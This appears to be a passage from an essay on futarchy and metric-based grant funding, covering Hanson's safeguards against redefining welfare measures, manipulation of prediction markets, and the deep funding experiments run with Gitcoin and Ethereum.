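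Averaging several months reduces ordinary noise. If the old index reads 120, 108 and 117 over three months and the new one reads 80, 78 and 82, the factor is 345 / 240, or about 1.44. September's reading of 88 on the new index then becomes 126.5 on the old scale. The trial run provides the readings for this calculation. Errors accumulate with each revision. If each splice has an independent error of about 3%, a series with four splices has an error of about 6%, so a fund that revises its metric every six months will soon know little about its long-term growth.

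Even an accurate factor for the total can be wrong for individual projects. Suppose two apps make up the whole index:

| | Old index, June | New index, June | New index in September if app A grows | New index in September if app B grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App A | 60 | 20 | 28 | 20 |
| App B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 68 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 88 | 88 |

The splice gives 132 whichever app grew. The old index would have reached 84 + 60 = 144 if app A grew, because each of app A's points on the new index was worth three on the old one, but only 60 + 68 = 128 if app B grew. The fund can therefore use a splice to follow the whole programme while the mix of projects stays roughly the same, but it has to keep the old formula running to work out what a particular project would have earned under it.

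## Changing a metric while bets depend on it

Advance notice protects developers who earn money under a formula. A fund that also runs a decision market has to consider the people who have bet on the metric, because they will try to forecast changes to the formula too.

Suppose a fund will give a grant to whichever of two apps traders expect to have more users in December. Under the present definition, app A would have 40,000 users and app B 36,000. But the fund may stop counting accounts less than three months old, which would cut A's figure to 25,000 and leave B's unchanged. If the bets settle on whatever definition applies in December, and traders put the chance of a change at one in three, the forecast for A is

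2/3 × 40,000 + 1/3 × 25,000 = 35,000,

so B gets the grant. Now suppose one of the formula's maintainers knows that the definition will stay the same. She can buy bets on A until its forecast passes 36,000. A then gets the grant, and her bets pay out on 40,000 users. She has both changed the decision and made money from it.

Hanson proposes several safeguards for futarchy in the October 2007 version of *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, a paper published in the *Journal of Political Philosophy* in 2013. He wrote them for a national government with courts and elected representatives, but a small fund has neither.

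### Settling old bets under old definitions

Hanson's first safeguard is to settle each bet under the definition that applied when traders made it. Legislators can change the definition for later bets, but the agencies that measure welfare have to keep publishing figures under every old definition that still has open bets. In the example, the forecast for A would return to 40,000, and the maintainer's inside knowledge would be worthless.

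The disadvantage is that agencies have to keep measuring welfare under old definitions. Hanson's simplest welfare measure covers the indefinite future, so they would have to do this for every past definition forever. In a later post, *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, he adds that each change puts another kind of asset into circulation, which is a reason to limit how often the definition changes. If bets lasted 20 years and the definition changed every six months, about 40 definitions would be in use at once. A trader who bought under one definition and sold under another couldn't simply cancel the two bets against each other.

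Old definitions also remain open to gaming. If the fund discovers that scripts are inflating A's user count, it can exclude scripted users from the new definition, but people with old bets on A still gain by running the scripts. The grant decision has already been made by then, but traders who expected this gaming would have allowed for it in their original forecasts, so it could have affected the decision.

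A fund can avoid most of these problems by keeping its bets short-term. If it changes the formula only in January and July, it can require every market to settle before the next change, so that all open bets use the same formula.

### Separating policies from definitions

Even when a metric's definition is fixed, people can change how they apply it. Suppose a bill would put the national statistics agency under the finance minister. If traders expect the minister to press the agency for better figures, they will forecast higher measured welfare and approve the bill. Hanson would therefore not let the markets decide such policies. He is also wary of letting the markets change the political process that produces the definition, such as the rules for electing the legislature.

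Many ordinary policies affect both welfare and its measurement. Suppose a law that encourages card payments would raise measured welfare by 0.04, but 0.03 of that would come from counting sales that shopkeepers already make but hide from the tax office. A court would need an estimate of those hidden sales to tell whether the law mainly changed the measurement, but the market estimates only the total effect.

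Hanson suggests splitting some proposals in two. If two countries were considering a treaty that included giving weight to each other's welfare, markets would judge the practical terms and voters would set the weights. This works less well when neither country wants one half without the other, because traders then have to forecast the vote.

The opposite problem is a definition of welfare with a policy written into it. A legislature that wants a particular road could define national welfare to include an extra 0.05 if the road exists. Even if the road lowered the rest of the measure by 0.02, traders would correctly forecast a net gain of 0.03, and the road would go ahead. The courts in Hanson's design would strike out such a clause, much as they stop tax laws from singling out one person too directly.

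Under his test, a definition fails if it too directly implements a specific policy that people want because of other measurable outcomes. The road fails because people want it for things like shorter journeys, which the measure could include instead. A penalty for violations of basic rights could pass because people may object to the violations themselves.

A legislator could disguise the road, for example by rewarding direct coastal roads for towns of 40,000 to 45,000 people when only one such town lacks one. Hanson relies on public outrage to catch the cases that courts miss, and says that, at worst, the system would revert to something like ordinary democracy. That seems reasonable for a legislature, since voters can remove its members. But in a DAO, the maintainers might favour a project by choosing which tokens count as deposits, and few members would notice.

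### Two markets and two definitions

None of these rules helps when the definition contains an honest mistake. For such mistakes, Hanson relies on the veto market, where bets pay out according to welfare as the law defines it at a later date, in this case a year later.

| Definition used to settle the bets | Expected welfare if the policy passes | Expected welfare if it doesn't | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
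| Today's | 0.54 | 0.50 | Approve |
| Next year's | 0.47 | 0.50 | Veto |

The policy in the table doesn't become law. Under the basic rule alone, it would have passed.

Traders in the second market have to guess whether the legislature will act. Suppose the policy would score 0.44 under a corrected definition and 0.54 if nobody corrects it. If traders put the chance of a correction at 70%, the price is

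0.7 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.54 = 0.47.

If traders put the chance of a correction at 30%, the price would be 0.51 and there would be no veto, though the policy would be just as harmful. In this example, the veto requires traders to put that chance above 40%. A slow or divided legislature therefore weakens the protection, even if everybody knows about the mistake.

Hanson also requires a price difference to be clear before it counts. He suggests, as one option, that it be at least twice the bid-ask spread (the gap between the best offers to buy and sell), averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. If every spread is 0.01, the differences of 0.04 and 0.03 in the table are both large enough. If every spread is 0.02, the difference of 0.04 is still just enough to approve the policy, but 0.03 is no longer enough to veto it. The second market will probably have wider spreads than the first because its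 traders must also forecast politics. A fund that copies this design should therefore accept weaker evidence for a veto than for an approval.

In the same example, Hanson would charge $100,000 to propose a policy and pay back ten times that amount if the policy passes. Proposing a policy that exploits a mistake in the definition would then be profitable on average whenever its chance of approval is above 10%, which makes a reliable veto more important.

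The veto can also block policies for reasons unrelated to mistakes. Suppose the current definition of welfare gives weight to clean rivers, but traders expect the opposition to win an election within the year and remove that weight. They may then forecast that an expensive plan to clean rivers will reduce welfare under next year's definition. The plan fails, even though the present legislature wants clean rivers and the current definition accurately reflects that. Expectations about the next majority can therefore block some current policies, although the veto market can't pass that majority's laws early.

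### What legislators know

Legislators often know more than traders about coming changes to the definition, and they can trade on this knowledge in either direction. Suppose traders think a correction is 70% likely, so the veto market stands at 0.47, but a legislator knows the correction won't happen. She can start buying at 0.47 and raise the price until the market no longer vetoes the policy. The policy then passes, and her bets settle at 0.54.

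The incentives are worse when she knows that a correction is certain. Suppose other traders think the correction is only 30% likely, so the price is 0.51, while the policy's true value under next year's definition is 0.44. If she sells enough to trigger the veto, the policy fails and her bets are void. If she sells only a little, the policy passes and she earns up to 0.07 a share. In the veto market, she therefore profits by allowing a policy that she knows to be harmful.

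Hanson is willing to accept this drawback, but one of his examples suggests a partial remedy. In his example of a company that lets a market decide whether to dismiss its chief executive, insiders have to trade under their own names, and their pay is public. If legislators had to do the same, other traders would notice one of them selling and ask why, although a legislator could still ask a friend to trade for her.

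In a large legislature, members of rival parties would probably know about the same correction, and some would prefer to stop the policy. A fund with three maintainers has much less protection. Before the market opens, it should publish every change it is considering, and it should bar the people who write the formula from trading.

### Welfare as next year's legislature defines it

Hanson suggests a recursive definition of welfare to avoid measuring old definitions forever. Today's total would combine this year's score with total welfare as the law will define it next year. Next year's total would include the following year's, and so on. With a discount of 5% a year, for example, the rule could be

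total this year = 0.05 × score this year + 0.95 × total next year.

Agencies would then need to measure only the current year's score under the current definition. At the end of the year, anyone holding a bet on the total would receive a small payment for that year's score and most of a bet on next year's total.

But most of the total would depend on definitions that nobody has written yet, because the first five years carry only 23% of the weight in this example. Whoever controls the definition after year five can influence decisions now.

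Suppose a proposal to fund an independent broadcaster would raise every year's score by 0.02 under an honest definition. Traders think that a hostile party may capture the legislature in five years and redefine welfare so that the broadcaster lowers each year's score by 0.08. If the chance of this is c, the proposal changes today's total by

0.02 − 0.77 × 0.10 × c.

The 0.77 is the weight on the later years, and the 0.10 is the difference between a gain of 0.02 and a loss of 0.08. If traders put the chance of capture above about 26%, the market rejects the broadcaster today, and the party will have stopped the broadcaster before winning an election.

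A captured legislature might also give every year a perfect score of 1. If the honest score was 0.50, a takeover in five years would raise today's total to 0.89. Traders would then favour anything that made the takeover more likely. Hanson's limits on changing the political process would rule out the most obvious proposals, such as a new electoral law, but not a tax cut just before an election, which could also help the party win.

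Hanson's other version is safer. It could, for example, average the annual scores over the next 20 years and add some weight for welfare as the law will define it at the end of that time. If today's definition governed the first 20 years and the discount rate was again 5%, later definitions would carry only 36% of the weight. The broadcaster would survive unless traders put the chance of capture above about 56%. But the agencies would have to keep measuring welfare under old definitions for up to 20 years. A fund whose bets last three months doesn't need either version.

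### Cheating only if the grant arrives

Someone who can corrupt the measurement of welfare can profit from bets on it, but Hanson doubts that this would often change a decision. Suppose welfare would be 0.48 under a new policy and 0.50 without it. A corrupt statistician who always adds 0.03 changes these figures to 0.51 and 0.53, so the policy is still rejected. To get it approved, he has to add 0.03 only if it passes, and market prices have to reflect this before the decision. He would need to bet a great deal of his own money or persuade rich traders that he was serious, without alerting the authorities.

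This is a good argument about national statistics, especially if several agencies measure welfare and the official figure is the median of their results. The closest case Hanson could find of someone damaging a company to win bets on its shares is that of Roger Duronio, an employee of the financial firm PaineWebber. In 2002, he sabotaged about 1,000 of the firm's computers after spending $20,000 on options that would pay if the share price fell. The attack did $3 million of damage, but the price didn't fall. Few people can change a large company's results, and even fewer can change a country's.

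The argument is weak for a small fund, because a grant applicant can easily change its own numbers and may have a reason to do so only if it gets the grant. Suppose app A would have 20,000 users with a grant and app B would have 18,000. B's developer buys bets that pay $1 for every user above 18,000 and are void unless B gets the grant. If B gets the grant, the developer can spend $2,000 on 5,000 fake users at 40 cents each and collect $5,000 from the bets. The fake users would earn the developer nothing without the grant.

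The developer doesn't have to promise anyone that it will cheat, because traders can work out the incentive from the public rules. They raise B's forecast to 23,000, and B wins the grant. Even without bets, the developer may want to look successful before the next round, and the grant can pay for the fakes.

Ranking applicants by how much the grant would add, as the Uniswap Foundation's second rule did, makes this particular problem worse. If B would have 17,000 real users without a grant and 18,000 with one, the grant adds 1,000. The 5,000 fake users raise the counted gain to 6,000, because they appear only if the developer gets the money.

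The fund can announce in advance that the bets will settle on the number of users left after an independent audit removes the fakes. If the audit is likely to find the fake users, traders have little reason to include them in the forecast. But an audit that catches only half of them would still leave B with 20,500 users, enough to win the grant. The fund should also stop applicants from betting on their own projects, though they can still bet through friends.

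### McCluskey's test cases

The safeguards so far leave a legislature in charge of the welfare formula. In a footnote, Hanson credits Peter McCluskey with a different approach, in which competing formulas are judged by how well they predict human choices. The legislature would choose a range of hypothetical choices between national outcomes, and private groups would propose formulas. Speculators would bet on how accurately each formula would predict the choices. Juries or the legislature would later decide some of the hypothetical choices, picked at random. At any time, the official formula would be the one that speculators expected to have the lowest error rate.

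For example, the jury might compare two countries in one test case. The first has an average income of $50,000 and a life expectancy of 78, and the second has an average income of $46,000 and a life expectancy of 82. A formula based only on income ranks the first country higher. If the jury chooses the second, that counts as an error by the formula. A formula that gives enough weight to life expectancy would also rank the second country higher.

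Choosing cases at random makes it hard to tailor a formula to them, and the jury only has to decide a sample. Legislators also can't simply insert a term that rewards their favourite road. But the people who choose the jury and the range of cases have a great deal of power, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate of a formula's error rate. If the true rate is 20%, a sample of 50 cases can give an estimate anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

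A more serious problem is that policies aren't random. Suppose that in one case in 500, people inflate national income by selling each other compliments. A sample of 50 has about a 10% chance of including such a case. A formula with this loophole could do very well on the tests, and people would then propose policies designed to exploit it. The range should therefore include cases built to break the leading formulas.

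In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, Hanson considers a related option that doesn't need bets on formulas. Officials would repeatedly ask random citizens to choose between two packages of outcomes, then fit a formula to the answers. The officials could focus on the comparisons they would learn most from. Either approach could change the official formula very often, so either would need fixed revision dates to limit how many old definitions still have open bets.

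### Betting on a jury's answers

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin inspired a similar experiment, deep funding, which divides money among the open-source projects that Ethereum relies on and the software those projects use in turn. This network can have tens of thousands of links, too many for experts to judge individually. In the original design, as described by the grants organisation Gitcoin, a jury examines a random sample of links, and AI models and other methods compete to match its answers. The organisers can then use the best model's weights for the whole network. David Gasquez's *Deep Funding* describes this as fixing the tests and scoring first, then letting any mechanism compete, which is close to McCluskey's idea.

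The later version adds a prediction market. Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta explain in *Deep Funding* that traders bet on the weight a jury would give a project if asked. They don't know which projects the jury will check, so, like Bentham's exam candidates, they have to prepare for all of them.

This reasoning requires random checks, but Yeung and colleagues would also let suspected manipulation, volatile prices or a payment trigger one. Take a project's originality score, which is the share of credit that it keeps instead of passing on to the software it uses. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the jury would give a project 0.8, and a 10% chance that news of copied code would reduce this to 0.3. The average is 0.75. Now suppose the jury always checks after such news but otherwise checks only one time in ten. The average score given a check is

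(0.10 × 0.3 + 0.09 × 0.8) / 0.19 = 0.54.

Since the bets count only if a check takes place, traders would price the project at 0.54, and it would receive too little money. The organisers could avoid this by settling the bets only on random checks and using other checks for investigations.

Yeung and colleagues expect the market to smooth out the quirks of individual jurors, provided that traders don't know how the jury will be biased. But traders can learn about biases that jurors share. One contestant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* measured how much other software relied on each project and found that this correlated slightly negatively with the jury's weights (−0.13). The jury gave high weights to the programs that run Ethereum, which few other projects build on, and only moderate weights to some heavily used libraries. The contestant dropped the measure. The jury may have been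 right, but a model built to match its answers would also reproduce its mistakes.

### Results of deep funding so far

The first trial, in late 2025, covered 45 projects. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, jurors made about 700 comparisons, and the winner of a 30-entry contest determined how the organisers divided the money. A separate market took more than $10,000 in bets and paid out based on the same comparisons. Of ten model builders who received money to trade with, five made a profit and three made small losses.

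This doesn't show that the market found the right weights, although the organisers called it good news. They had supplied about $44,000 to make trading possible and got back about $38,000, so their loss probably funded some of the traders' profits. The bets also settled according to the jury's opinions, and the jurors often disagreed.

Allan Niemerg, who built a new voting app for the next round, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that jurors in the trial disagreed 40% of the time about which project should rank higher. If all comparisons were equally hard and jurors voted independently with equal accuracy, each would pick the right project about 72% of the time. Even a perfect model would then disagree with about 28% of individual votes, which makes it hard to distinguish a good model from a slightly better one.

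Jurors also had trouble judging how much more valuable one project was than another. Their typical answer was five times, but the weights that best fitted all their answers implied a typical ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, a programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After the organisers combined all the votes, Solidity's share of the funding was about a quarter. Niemerg points out that the juror could not see this effect.

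The new app shows jurors a summary of each project and an AI model's suggested answer. Jurors liked the summaries, but the suggestions could make the test circular. The suggestions are based on weights by Gasquez, who also competes in Gitcoin's prediction contests. If jurors follow them, models that resemble those weights will score better, whether or not the weights are right. The organisers could measure this effect by hiding the suggestions from a random half of the jurors.

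Contestants have also learned from the scoring. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one contestant describes starting with almost equal weights and making them steadily more unequal. Every step improved the score, which showed the contestant how strongly the jury favoured its top projects without revealing anything new about the projects. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, duemelin similarly chose to rely on the contest's own data and scoring formula instead of outside evidence. Both are sensible ways to predict a jury, but the organisers limit the first by hiding some of the votes until the final scoring.

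The next round has $350,000 to divide among 98 projects and the software they use, and this time market prices will set the shares. The round was still open when the organisers reported on it in 2026. By then it had drawn about 500 judgments from 50 people, but only $1,500 in trades.

With so little trading, the defence against self-promotion may not work. Suppose a project is due $35,000 and the jury would set its originality score at 80%, so it would keep $28,000 and pass on $7,000. The project could try to keep everything by buying tokens until the market price implied 100% originality. The organisers say this would lose money, because the tokens would pay only 80 cents each. But if the project paid 90 cents on average, it would lose 10 cents a token and would have to buy 70,000 tokens to lose the extra $7,000. It could buy that many only if other traders were willing to sell them.

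Getting enough jurors has been difficult too. Only about 20 people completed the new app's full set of questions in the first three months. Niemerg recommends requiring every project to supply at least one evaluator before it can receive money. This would bring in people who know the software well but have a financial interest in the result. The organisers could at least keep them from judging comparisons that include their own project.

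A three-person committee decides which judgments will count when the bets settle. Two members come from the Dev Tools Guild, whose software is among the candidates for funding. The third is one of the round's operators, who added the deep funding project to the list of candidates. The organisers describe the committee as a stopgap, acknowledge that it has significant power and have asked for advice on its design. Nothing suggests that its members have misused this power, but by rejecting a few judgments they could change the traders' profits and the standard that future models learn to match. The committee could reduce this risk by reviewing judgments with the projects' names hidden and publishing the reason for each rejection before anyone calculates the results.
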